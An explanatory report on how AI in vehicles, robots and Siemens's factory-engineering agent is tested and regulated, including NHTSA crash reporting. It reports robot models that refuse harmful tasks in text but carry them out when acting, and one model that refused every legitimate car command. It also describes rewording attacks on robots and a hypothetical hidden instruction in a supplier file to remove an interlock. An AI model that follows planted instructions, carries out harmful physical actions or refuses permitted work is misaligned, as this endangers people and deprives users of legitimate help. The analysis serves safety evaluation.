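| Security testing | Carmakers and approval authorities | Ways to break into a vehicle or tamper with its software | Yes, for road vehicles under UN Regulation 155 |
| Automated search for failures | Test engineers and university researchers | Driving scenes or spoken requests that the system handles badly | Not by name. Regulation 185 lets the manufacturer propose its own test methods |
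| Hostile or hazardous instructions | Mostly outside researchers | The share of harmful requests that a model refuses | In the EU, only for general-purpose models with systemic risk |

### Security testing under Regulation 155

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes security testing a condition of type approval. A carmaker first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its processes for managing cyber risks. For each vehicle type, it must then assess the risks, protect against them and test whether the protection works. The authority or its technical service also tests a vehicle, focusing on a sample of the risks the maker rated as high. The authority must refuse approval if the maker's own testing was insufficient. Afterwards, the maker must report at least once a year on new attacks and whether its protections still work.

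Under Regulation 155, as under Regulation 185, an outside authority can keep a product off the market. But Regulation 155 predates language models in cars. Its annex lists dozens of threats, including forged messages from other vehicles, tampered updates, malicious apps and interference with sensors, but not misleading instructions to a learned model. Carmakers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so a company whose voice assistant can unlock doors probably ought to include such instructions in its assessment, though an authority would have little to check that part against.

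The regulation mentions ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. It places no direct duty on suppliers. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain the approval, and that they must pass security requirements on to any supplier that could introduce a risk. A carmaker that buys a language model therefore has to secure the supplier's cooperation by contract.

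Regulation 155 doesn't cover robots. From January 2027 the EU's Machinery Regulation will require control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, but unlike Regulation 155, it doesn't require an authority to run its own test before sale.

### How an automated search works

Suppose a simulated driving scene has ten settings, such as the car's speed, the point where a pedestrian steps out and the height of the sun. If each setting has ten possible values, there are 10 billion scenes. At 30 seconds each, one computer would need about 9,500 years to run them all. A search algorithm tries a tiny fraction of them and uses the results to decide where to look next:

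1. It proposes perhaps 20 scenes at random, each of them a list of ten values.
2. A simulator runs the driving model through every scene.
3. A program scores the danger, for example by the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian.
4. The algorithm keeps the scenes with the smallest gaps, swaps values between pairs of them, changes a few values at random, and returns to step 2.

One early scene might have a low sun and a gap of 3 metres, and another might have a pedestrian who steps out late and a gap of 2 metres. A scene that combines the low sun and the late pedestrian may produce a collision that neither produced alone.

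The algorithm will also find collisions that no driver could avoid. A car at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking, even with no reaction time, so hitting somebody who steps out 8 metres ahead reveals little about the model. Testers have to exclude such scenes. They also can't turn the number of failures into a crash rate, because the search favours dangerous scenes by design.

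*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a study by BMW researchers and a Munich academic, applied this kind of search to sentences instead of driving scenes. The researchers described each request to a navigation assistant by 13 features, which have 11.7 million possible combinations. The features include the type of venue, the cuisine, the speaker's politeness and errors such as missing or misheard words. A language model turned each chosen combination into a sentence, the assistant answered, and the search program scored the answer. The program then combined features from the requests the assistant had handled worst to make new requests. Across 234,000 tests, some of them on general-purpose language models, the search found on average 2.5 times as many failures as other methods.

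In September BMW and the Technical University of Munich published a larger study with over a million tests, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026). It added a BMW prototype that controls windows, lights and heating to the systems tested. The researchers also rewarded the search algorithm for finding failures unlike those it had already found, because many versions of the same mistake are of little use to an engineer. The table gives the average number of failures found in a two-hour run on BMW's own systems.

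| BMW system | Language model inside | Diversified search | Random requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation assistant | GPT-4o | 121 | 103 |
| Navigation assistant | GPT-5 | 137 | 123 |
| Navigation assistant | Kimi K2 Thinking | 171 | 148 |
| Car-control prototype | GPT-4o | 293 | 281 |
| Car-control prototype | GPT-5 | 31 | 32 |
| Car-control prototype | Kimi K2 Thinking | 123 | 121 |

On the navigation assistant, the original search without the diversity reward found more failures, between 152 and 245. On the car-control prototype, the diversified search had almost no advantage over random requests. The choice of language model mattered far more there. GPT-4o had about nine times as many failures as GPT-5, although a slower model also completes fewer tests in two hours.

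Many of these failures would only annoy a driver. Navigation replies are scored on relevance (weighted 0.55), directness (0.30) and a helpful follow-up (0.15), and a reply fails below 0.75. A relevant reply with a helpful follow-up therefore fails, at 0.70, if it rambles badly. The grader is another language model, and it makes mistakes. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with people, it reached 0.96 for car control but only 0.71 for navigation.

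### Missing warnings and unsafe voice commands

BMW has also tested for missing safety warnings, a fault that could get somebody hurt. A driver who asks how to fit a child seat needs the relevant warning from the owner's manual, but an assistant that summarises the manual may leave it out. Giebisch, Friedl and colleagues worked on automatic fact-checking for CarExpert, a BMW assistant, in *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models* (2025). In 2026, BMW let outsiders try to find cases where the warnings were missing.

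*DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) describes the contest, in which four programs, three of them from outside BMW, had two hours per set-up to find questions that BMW's assistant answered without the necessary warning. The winner, from a Brazilian university, found omissions of 57% to 60% of the manuals' warnings when the assistant ran on GPT-4o mini, and of about a third when it ran on GPT-5. A BMW employee's program came last overall, behind a baseline that picked warnings at random and asked about them.

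That baseline is the more worrying result, because BMW's assistant left out the warning in 20% to 24% of its answers to these fairly ordinary questions. Drivers would see a lower rate, because every question in the contest concerned a topic with a warning, and the automatic grader made some errors.

An assistant that operates the car can do more direct harm. In *From Intent to Action*, Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on 202 voice commands, each with a speaker, a vehicle state and a list of available functions. The models had to choose among seven responses, including carrying out the command, refusing, and asking for confirmation. For example, if a passenger in a parked car says "unlock all doors", the assistant should ask for confirmation. If a driver on a motorway wants lane assistance off, the assistant should leave that to the manual controls.

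The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, chose the expected response 89.1% of the time, but it also approved 3 (1.9%) of the 161 commands that it should not have carried out immediately. At that rate, 10,000 such commands a day across a fleet would lead to about 190 wrong approvals. General safety guidance does not solve the problem. With it, the smallest model approved none of the 161 commands but also refused all 41 that it should have carried out. Afroze and colleagues conclude that a separate layer must check permissions and the vehicle's state before any function runs, much as a safety controller checks a robot's movements.

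### Whether robots refuse

The low-cost robot arm described earlier attempted every hazardous job in 15 trials, even though its model had declined the same jobs when asked beforehand. Two larger studies have since found the same inconsistency in much stronger models.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026) gave seven frontier models five hazardous jobs and changed only how the models responded. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions. When they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused between 18% and 25%, depending on the form of control. The researchers then ran 864 trials on a real robot. Six models refused 18% of the trials in which they commanded the position of the grippers, and three of those models refused 41% when they commanded the joints instead. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but never refused when it controlled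 the real robot.

Some of the failures to refuse occurred because models mistook one object for another, but giving them a list of the objects did not raise the refusal rate in simulation. Models refused most often when an instruction sounded violent. In physical trials where they controlled the gripper, they refused to stab a doll in 70 of 118 attempts, but refused only 8 of 254 attempts at two tasks that were dangerous because of what an ordinary-looking object contained. The same models could describe those dangers in text. Because there were only five tasks, each with one wording, the exact percentages may not carry over to other tasks, but every model refused less once it controlled the robot.

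*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of hazards in simulation, using 91 dangerous household scenes and 12 harmless ones for comparison. Twelve general-purpose models controlled the robot through simple commands such as "pick" and "place", and eight vision-language-action models (VLAs) controlled it directly. The table shows some of the results. In the remaining attempts, the robot failed at the job without causing harm.

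| Model | Called the job risky when asked | Refused when acting | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| π0.5, an open VLA | – | 0% | 19.0% |
| π0.5 after further training | – | 0% | 34.6% |

In almost half of the harmful attempts, the general-purpose models never mentioned the victim or the hazard. They did worst on poisoning risks, such as putting medicine within a baby's reach, causing harm in 61% of those attempts. Rewording a request to hide or excuse the danger made little difference, so a robot's owner could cause an accident with an innocent instruction. The simulator can't show fire or injury, and harm here means that the robot created the dangerous arrangement.

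The results for VLAs matter most to robot makers that train their own. The recordings used to train a VLA usually contain no refusals. Further training on harmless jobs made π0.5 more capable, and its harm rate rose from 19% to 35%. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *HazardArena*, which pairs safe and dangerous scenes that need nearly identical movements, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. Four VLAs trained only on the safe versions also became better at the dangerous ones.

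Robots can be trained to refuse hazardous jobs. Chen and colleagues added training examples in which the robot approaches a hazardous job and then withdraws, which cut the share of hazardous jobs that a real arm completed from 39.6% to 0.4%. The method is promising, but the model had partly learned to recognise surface patterns, and it did worse when safe and dangerous scenes looked or sounded alike. A robot maker would have to test the method on hazards absent from the training data.

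None of these studies tested Figure's Helix or the model that runs Atlas. But they show a weakness in the EU's rule on adversarial testing, which applies to the developer of a large general-purpose model. A lab could test its model thoroughly in text and find that it refuses nearly all harmful requests, and a robot maker could then connect that model to a robot arm, where it refuses very few.

### Context-aware safeguards and hardware limits

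Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argued in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, April 2026) that robots need layered safeguards that take account of context. A chatbot can treat a request for a bomb recipe as dangerous whoever asks. But a robot pouring hot water makes much the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a hand, so neither the instruction nor the movement is enough to tell whether the action is safe. Some of the same researchers had found that they could get robots to accept dangerous instructions by rewording them, without tampering with any hardware.

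Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) lists three proposed defences. Developers would give the model explicit rules, place safety checks at several stages between instruction and movement, and train the model on data about safe and unsafe actions. Robey says shutting down at predefined limits was often enough in the past because engineers could anticipate most risks.

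A defender of conventional engineering could argue that certified limits on speed, force and distance work whatever the model decides, whereas all the proposed defences rely on a learned model's judgement. This is a good argument for collisions. *Open questions in physical AI safety*, an online essay, distinguishes "action safety", such as avoiding collisions and excessive force, from "decision safety", which concerns whether an action was right in its context. It considers action safety well handled by existing methods. Hardware limits fall short on decision safety.

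| Event | Limits on speed, force and distance | A check of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| The arm swings towards a worker | Stop or slow the arm | Adds little |
| The robot closes a door on a cat | May soften the blow | Could prevent it |
| The robot pours hot water on a hand | Prevent it only by keeping the robot away from people | Could prevent it |
| The robot leaves medicine beside a baby | Do nothing | Could prevent it |

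In the last case, the robot moves slowly, touches nobody and may be in another room when the harm occurs, so no force sensor could detect the mistake. Hardware limits may well be enough for a robot that stacks known crates behind a fence, but they can't be enough for a household robot that handles whatever it finds.

The evidence for the three defences is uneven. Rules in the prompt seem to help only modestly. When Chang and colleagues reminded the models that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings, refusals rose from 27% to 37%. Separate checks look more promising, because most models recognised the danger when somebody asked. GPT-6 Astra missed 11% of the hazardous jobs when asked and failed to refuse 43% when acting. If the two kinds of miss were independent, a robot that used both would let through:

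0.11 × 0.43 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%

If the acting model never refused a job that the check had missed, the figure would be 11%. The true figure is probably between the two estimates, since both answers come from the same model. The check should also run more than once, because 88% of the refusals in the simulated household scenes came before the arm moved.

Barez co-authored the *Science Robotics* paper, but argues in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that even 5% is far too high for a robot to rely on such checks where its arm could hit someone. Barez wants a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, neither of which would depend on the AI being right. The two positions are compatible because certified hardware should handle collisions, and checks of context should reduce the harm that the hardware can't detect.

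Other researchers are working on how to build those checks. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, favours separate safety modules and adds a third category, whether the robot respects people's intentions and expectations. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) addresses navigation, where a robot may need to move through the same hallway differently when it is crowded, empty or part of an emergency route.

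### What firms disclose

BMW is the clearest example of an industrial firm that publishes this kind of testing. Its researchers describe their methods, report how many failures they found and how often the automatic grader was wrong, and let outside teams attack the car-manual assistant. An outsider can learn more from this than from Samsung's brief safety framework.

A frontier lab's system card has a different advantage, because its results are for one particular model that the lab has released. BMW's studies tested its systems with several language models in turn, so a customer can't tell how the assistant in a particular car would have scored. The studies also don't give a failure rate at which BMW would delay a release. The researchers sent malicious requests to general-purpose language models, not to BMW's assistant, so the studies don't include a refusal rate for the assistant.

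Carmakers disclose more about their security testing to the approval authority than to the public. Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to give the authority documents describing its tests and their outcomes. The authority uploads the approval and its supporting documents to a secure database for its counterparts in other countries, and must keep any trade secrets in them confidential. A carmaker may therefore have passed a compulsory outside test, which few AI labs have had to do, without publishing anything a buyer could read.

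## Engineering and language models trained by manufacturers

An engineering model does not control a machine directly, so its mistakes usually affect one only if other software and at least one engineer miss them. Siemens, the German industrial group, has two projects of this kind. Its Industrial Foundation Model is still in development, and its Eigen Engineering Agent is on sale.

### Siemens's foundation model

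Ordinary language models handle text and photographs well but struggle with many of the files that engineers use. *Industrial Foundation Models Are Transforming Engineering and Manufacturing* (Segall, 2025) lists 3D models, 2D drawings, schematics and live sensor readings among the data an industrial model has to learn from. Siemens' *Teaching AI to speak the language of Engineering and Manufacturing* adds parts lists, process simulations and toolpaths, which are the routes a cutting tool takes through a block of metal. Given the shape of a part, the model is meant to recommend tools and a cutting strategy, and to justify them.

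Siemens plans to build the model with 150 petabytes (150 million gigabytes) of product data and patents, according to Automation World's *Siemens Bets Big on Industrial AI's Future*. Much of the most useful data belongs to other companies. Siemens formed a data alliance on 23 September 2025 with the machine-tool makers Grob, Trumpf, Chiron, Renishaw and Heller, the Voith Group and a laboratory at RWTH Aachen University (Siemens, 2025). Members will exchange anonymised engineering and machine data, which Siemens will use to generate programs for machine tools, among other things. Records of tool collisions and scrapped parts could help train a model to avoid these errors, but the announcement does not say whether members will share them.

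Siemens was using Microsoft's Azure cloud but saying little about how it was making the model, according to a Bloomberg column that TechCentral republished in June 2025. The Siemens blog describes the model as "fine-tuned" for industry, so the company may be adapting someone else's model rather than training one from scratch. Segall, who heads the project, warns that inaccuracies in a factory can lead to "hazardous failures". Neither Segall's article nor the blog gives any test results.

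### An agent that makes the changes itself

Siemens launched Eigen on 20 April 2026 for users of TIA Portal, the software engineers use to program the company's factory controllers (Siemens, 2026). Eigen reads the whole project and carries out work in it, whereas a chatbot can suggest code for an engineer to copy. According to Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*, Eigen writes control code, creates test routines and fixes errors that stop the code from compiling. It also reads electrical designs and configures networks and motor drives.

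The launch announcements do not name the language model inside Eigen. Eigen is probably the successor to Siemens's Engineering Copilot, because Siemens now describes Eigen at the older product's web address. According to Antomatix's *Siemens engineering Copilot*, the Copilot used a GPT model on Microsoft's cloud. A diagram in Isoketo's *Engineering Copilot TIA* (2026) shows the Copilot's requests going to more than one language model. Eigen may therefore rely on a frontier lab's model, with Siemens supplying the tools and project data. If so, Siemens could change how Eigen behaves by switching models, as BMW's tests of its car-control prototype suggest.

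### From generated code to a running machine

Most factory machines are controlled by a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs many times a second. Engineers call each cycle a scan.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent for code that makes a gripper pick up a steel part. The program closes the gripper, waits half a second and lifts, when it should wait for a sensor to confirm the grip. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example. If closing times follow a bell curve with an average of 0.3 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds, the wait is too short about once in 30,000 cycles, and 50 test cycles will almost certainly all succeed. If a year of wear raises the average to 0.4 seconds, the wait is too short 2.3% of the time, or about 33 times in a shift of 1,440 cycles, and the machine may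 drop a part each time.

Several checks could stop this mistake from hurting anyone:

1. The compiler translates the program for the controller. It accepts this program, because the code is grammatically correct.
2. The agent runs its own tests. They catch the mistake only if one of them includes a slow gripper.
3. Engineers connect the program to a simulated machine. This works if they vary the closing time.
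4. An engineer reads the code and approves it. The commands are in the right order, so a hurried reader could overlook the missing sensor check.
5. The plant's safety system stops the machine when somebody opens a gate or crosses a light beam. It can't keep the part from falling, but it can keep people out from under it.

Many incorrect programs still compile. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 301 programming tasks and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. Across four ways of generating the code, 84% of the programs compiled, but only 72% matched the reference throughout. When the models wrote code directly, the share that matched fell from 87% for the shortest tasks to 49% for the longest.

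Some of the errors were brief. In a sample of 157 faulty programs, checking only the final outputs would have missed 98. If a scan takes 10 milliseconds, an error that spans two scans lasts only 20 milliseconds. A heavy motor would hardly respond to it, but an electronic counter or another controller might.

Simulation can reveal mistakes about the machine as well as the code. Kim and colleagues ran generated programs in a simulated plant on 100 tasks, with 473 sets of conditions in total. GPT-5.5 completed the task in 84% of easy cases but only 25% of hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. A program can also finish its task but break a safety rule along the way, for example by starting a movement before a required condition (an interlock) is met. On hard tasks involving motion, GPT-5.5's programs broke at least one such rule in 65% of the cases that ran.

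These results probably understate what a current agent can do. Better models than GPT-5.5 now exist. Each model in this test also had only one attempt at a program and, unlike Eigen, could not run it and fix the faults.

How much feedback helps depends on where it comes from. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) cites earlier work in which a syntax checker, a compiler and a model checker (a program that searches for ways to break a stated rule) raised the success rate of generated PLC code from 47% to 72%. The paper also notes that language models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback. But Kim and colleagues tried four published methods that add such checks and found no consistent improvement in the simulated plant's behavior.

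One reason is that every check is limited in what it covers. *SemaPLC* (2026) explains that formal verification covers only the properties somebody specified, and a test run covers only the inputs somebody tried. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, the same system wrote a program and the rules for checking it. Both required the receiving device to confirm that it had the part before the gripper let go. In the plant, the device could confirm this only after the gripper had let go, so the program could never finish its job even though it passed all its checks.

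Eigen could make the same kind of mistake, since it writes test routines and, according to Siemens (2026), validates its own output before an engineer reviews it. One remedy is to write the tests separately from the code. Chen and colleagues had a language model write the tests first, hid them from the separate session that wrote the programs, and then used them to choose among several candidate programs. This selection, together with repairs to code that failed to compile, raised the share of correct programs from 75% to 83%. A customer's own tests would be more independent, because a model that writes both the tests and the code can misinterpret the specification the same way in both.

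According to Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, Siemens states that it can't guarantee the correctness of generated code and that engineers must check it. Its marketing makes this check harder to rely on. Isoketo's slides advertise the older copilot with the line "No need to be proficient in SCL", the language the copilot writes, but an engineer who can't write SCL will be a poor judge of the code. Siemens also presents Eigen as an answer to the shortage of experienced automation engineers, the people best able to review its work.

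The plant's safety system is the strongest of the five checks because it doesn't depend on the generated program. Siemens's fail-safe controllers keep safety code separate from standard code. *TIAX library development workflow and safety*, a forum thread about a different Siemens programming tool, explains that engineers can use that tool's code libraries only in the standard part. The launch announcements for Eigen don't state whether it may write code for the safety part.

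Even a mistake outside the safety program can weaken the protection. The robot arm in the earlier laser-scanner example moved at 1 metre per second and needed a boundary 1.23 metres away. Suppose an agent sets the motor drive to 2 metres per second by mistake, and the arm brakes at the same rate as before. Braking now takes 0.8 seconds:

worker: 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.8) = 1.52 m

arm: 2.0 × 0.15 + ½ × 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.10 m

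The boundary would have to be 2.62 metres away. The arm could still hit the worker even if the scanner and safety controller both worked correctly. A speed limit in the safety controller itself would prevent this, which is a good reason to have one wherever an agent can change the drive settings.

In a chemical plant, an error is more likely to be a wrong number in a long list. On 25 November 2026 Siemens announced a version of Eigen for chemical plants, and the chemical company BASF is testing it. Eigen chooses a template from the project's library for each sensor, valve or pump, and fills in settings such as alarm limits from the engineers' spreadsheets. It works separately from the running plant, and checks the result against the spreadsheets and the customer's standards before engineers apply any change.

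These checks should catch most copying errors. But if a spreadsheet wrongly lists a pressure alarm as 80 bar instead of 8, a result that copies the wrong figure will pass. A separate shutdown system would still protect the plant, unless its pressure limit came from the same spreadsheet.

### Siemens's checklist and its published results

Siemens's *How do you engineer GenAI Solutions?*, a blog post about a European research project called ELFMo, gives a good description of what to test before such an industrial model goes into use. The post comes from the company's simulation-software group, not from the Eigen team, and carries a disclaimer that it is not a commitment to deliver. The table sets the post's main items beside what Siemens's announcements report about Eigen. A dash means the announcements give no result.

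| Checklist item | Published for Eigen |
|---|---|
| Accuracy against known correct answers | "Up to 80 percent" higher solution quality, with no definition or test set |
| Robustness to altered or unfamiliar inputs | – |
| Rejection of unsafe inputs, and adversarial testing | – |
| Repeatable answers and well-calibrated confidence | – |
| Speed | Two to five times as fast as manual work |
| Expert review of critical tasks | Customers' engineers review and approve the results |
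| Monitoring for worsening performance | – |

The figure for quality is hard to interpret. If quality meant the share of jobs done correctly, a rise from 50% to 90% would be an 80% improvement, and one job in ten would still be wrong. "Up to" also suggests that the figure is the best case. Siemens ran pilots with more than 100 companies in 19 countries, so it should be able to publish more useful figures, such as how often engineers rejected or corrected Eigen's work and how many of the errors could have been dangerous.

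Siemens offers a free one-month trial, so outsiders can run their own tests. Antomatix built a small conveyor project and planted a fault in it, so that the motor would run only while the start and stop signals were both on. It then asked Eigen why the motor would not start. The article describes the test but not whether Eigen found the fault.

The missing adversarial tests matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. Eigen reads specifications and electrical designs, some of which may come from suppliers. Someone could hide an instruction in one of these files, for example to remove an interlock, and an engineer reviewing hundreds of changes might not notice the deletion. An adversarial test would show whether Eigen follows such an instruction.

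### Where plant checks may be enough

Manufacturers can reasonably argue that much of what frontier labs test is irrelevant to them. A test of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon shows little about whether it can program a conveyor. An engineering model has a narrow use, a contract can specify who approves its work, and the plant has to pass its own safety assessment whoever wrote the code. The Bloomberg column also argues for limiting AI in factories to the task at hand. Schneider Electric's *Engineering at scale* (2025) describes a competing product that builds PLC code from the company's trusted libraries. The product has guardrails around the model and follows the principle of "determinism over probability".

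Physics simulation works best as a protection against a model's errors when the model only searches for designs. SemiWiki (2026) quotes Hemmelgarn, who runs Siemens's software business, as saying that AI picks out promising designs to simulate while "the physics engine does not change". If the model proposes a weak bracket, the simulation shows it bending, and the company has lost only some computing time. The protection is weaker if the model also sets up the simulation. If the model enters the wrong load, the physics engine will accurately calculate how the bracket behaves under a load it won't face in use. Siemens warns in its checklist post that unchecked errors can lead to flawed simulations.

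For control code, the argument is only partly right. The plant needs its checks anyway, but a single customer can't easily tell how often the agent makes dangerous mistakes. If the agent makes one in every 1,000 jobs, a customer that gives it 50 jobs has about a 5% chance of seeing one. A supplier that collected results from 100 such customers would expect to see five. Supplier testing is therefore still useful, even where every customer's plant is well protected.

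A lab-style test of how much a model helps attackers would also be relevant. A model that is unusually good at industrial control code could help an intruder write code that damages a plant, and a plant's safety assessment doesn't measure how much the model helps attackers elsewhere. Siemens has some control over misuse because Eigen is a subscription service and Siemens can cut off a customer. It wouldn't have that control over a similar model if it published the weights.

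### MiMo, FoxBrain, EXAONE and Gauss

The argument from narrow use hardly applies to a general-purpose language model, because its maker doesn't know what people will ask of it. Xiaomi, LG, Foxconn and Samsung have trained such models, and their approaches to releasing them have differed widely, as these examples from 2024 and 2025 show.

| Model | Access | Maker's Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
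| Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Flash (December 2025) | Anyone can download the weights and use them commercially | None |
| LG EXAONE 4.0 (July 2025) | Anyone can download the weights, but the licence restricts commercial use | AI Business Pledge |
| Foxconn FoxBrain (March 2025) | Designed first for the company's internal work | None |
| Samsung Gauss2 (November 2024) | Samsung's own staff and products | Frontier Commitments and AI Business Pledge |

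None of the four companies published a safety policy comparable to a leading frontier lab's, and none was among the twelve companies whose frontier safety policies METR compared. Samsung came closest with a short framework. Its tests are sensible for a phone assistant but don't measure whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

Tests for dangerous abilities matter most for models with public weights, such as MiMo and EXAONE. The maker can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. A high refusal rate in the original version would therefore be little reassurance. To know the risk, the maker has to measure before release what the model can do, including with its refusals removed.

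Xiaomi and LG could fairly argue that their models add little danger if they trail the best models already available to download at everything dangerous. A maker has to test for dangerous abilities to know whether this is true. General benchmark scores are a weak substitute for those tests, because a model can be mediocre overall and still be good at finding software vulnerabilities.

Foxconn has a better case for lighter testing as long as FoxBrain stays in-house. It built the model on Meta's Llama 3.1 architecture for tasks such as data analysis, document work and writing code. A bad meeting summary does little harm, and Foxconn can restrict who uses the model. But if its engineers put code that FoxBrain wrote into factory controllers, that code needs the same independent tests and safety limits as Eigen's.

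## Crash reports, investigations and recalls for vehicles

No test before sale can cover everything a driving model will meet, so regulators also need reports of its failures on the road. This matters most in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and can order recalls. But the reports cover only collisions, so an operator does not have to report a driverless car that speeds past a school or drives around a stopped school bus without causing a crash.

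### Who has to report, and when

Since 2021 NHTSA has collected these reports under its Standing General Order. As NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, the duty falls only on the manufacturers, developers and operators that the order names. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) put their number at 106 in May 2026. A named company goes through these steps:

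1. It receives notice of a crash. This can come from anywhere, including the car's own data, a lawsuit or a news story, and the company must act on it even before verifying it.
2. It checks whether the crash happened on a public road in the United States, and whether the driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it.
3. It compares the outcome with the order's criteria, which are stricter for automated driving than for driver assistance.
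4. It files an electronic form. The deadline runs from the day the company received notice, not from the day of the crash.
5. If it later learns something new about certain items, such as the severity of the injuries, it sends an update by the 15th of the following month.

The 30-second rule covers crashes that happen just after a human takes over. Suppose a driver-assistance system drifts towards a barrier, and the driver grabs the wheel and hits another car 12 seconds later. The system was off at impact, but the maker must still report the crash if somebody went to hospital. NHTSA wants the window to cover the handover and any confusion about who was driving.

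A vehicle can also be "involved" in a crash without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the car behind it swerves into a cyclist, the robotaxi's operator has to report the crash.

| Outcome | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Before June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days | Within one day, with an update after ten |
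| An airbag deploys | Within five days | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | Within five days | No report | Within five days |
| Lesser property damage | By the 15th of the next month, with exceptions | No report | Monthly, for all automated-driving crashes |
| Near miss or traffic violation without a crash | No report | No report | No report |

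The exceptions for lesser damage mostly apply when someone else hits the vehicle. For example, an operator need not report a crash in which a human driver bumps its waiting robotaxi and causes $600 of damage, but it must report a crash with the same damage if the robotaxi hit the other car.

The current rules took effect on 16 June 2025. Besides changing the criteria and deadlines, NHTSA stopped asking companies to file a report in months without crashes. It also now usually accepts one report when several companies share responsibility for a vehicle. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain why it dropped the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, but NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a serious crash.

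In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the formal report five days later.

### What the public sees

NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets, which it updates monthly. The spreadsheets list the company, the car's model, the month, the type of road, what the car hit and, usually, a short narrative of the crash. NHTSA removes the exact date and part of the vehicle's identification number to protect privacy.

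A company can also claim that three items are confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. NHTSA still sees the full report but withholds these items from the public until its chief counsel rules on the claim.

The spreadsheets are a poor basis for ranking companies, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. A company that monitors its cars closely may also look worse than one that doesn't. Some cars send crash data to the maker within minutes, but if a car sends nothing, the maker may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that driver assistance was on.

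Consumer Reports describes two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance system. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal crash investigators contacted the company. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed the data collection programme to send crash data.

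NHTSA opened an investigation in 2025 because Tesla had reported some crashes involving driver-assistance systems several months after they happened (Hawkins, The Verge). Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection.

### The 2026 renewal

A federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information like this, and companies can ignore a request without valid approval. The office had last approved the order in March 2023, for three years. NHTSA asked for public comments on a renewal in March 2026 and received fourteen. In May it decided to keep the order as it was and asked the office for three more years. The renewal is officially "with modifications", which refers to the changes made in June 2025.

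The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' association, objected to continuing the order in its current form. If the order had to continue, the alliance wanted NHTSA to drop driver assistance from it. About half of new American vehicles in the 2025 model year were available with steering assistance combined with adaptive cruise control, so the order will soon cover most new cars. The alliance argued that a duty that broad should come from a formal regulation, and that NHTSA can rely on owners' complaints and the "early warning" reports carmakers already file.

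Those early warning reports are a weak substitute for Level 2 crash reports. NHTSA says they arrive quarterly, cover deaths and injuries only when somebody alleges a defect, and do not identify which cars had driver assistance. It also says Level 2 reports have informed many of its investigations. Most of the large driving models that carmakers train themselves now run in Level 2 cars, so the alliance's proposal would remove the best federal source of crash data about those models.

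The alliance is more convincing about the workload. NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the order, most of it from allowing two hours for each of 9,574 reports and updates. That estimate leaves out the time spent on crashes that turn out not to be reportable. The alliance says carmakers receive about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year. If each took half an hour to check, that would add 9,000 hours, nearly half of NHTSA's total. Even then, the whole industry would need only about 15 full-time employees to comply, which is not a heavy burden for companies that sell nearly 16 million vehicles a year.

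The alliance also wanted to cut the 30-second window to five seconds, to match a UN rule. The data would then no longer include the crash that happened 12 seconds after the driver took over. Tesla already uses a five-second window in its own safety statistics, so the federal reports are one of the few places where such a crash still counts against the system. NHTSA kept the 30-second window but said it would reconsider it when it makes the order a permanent regulation, as it plans to do.

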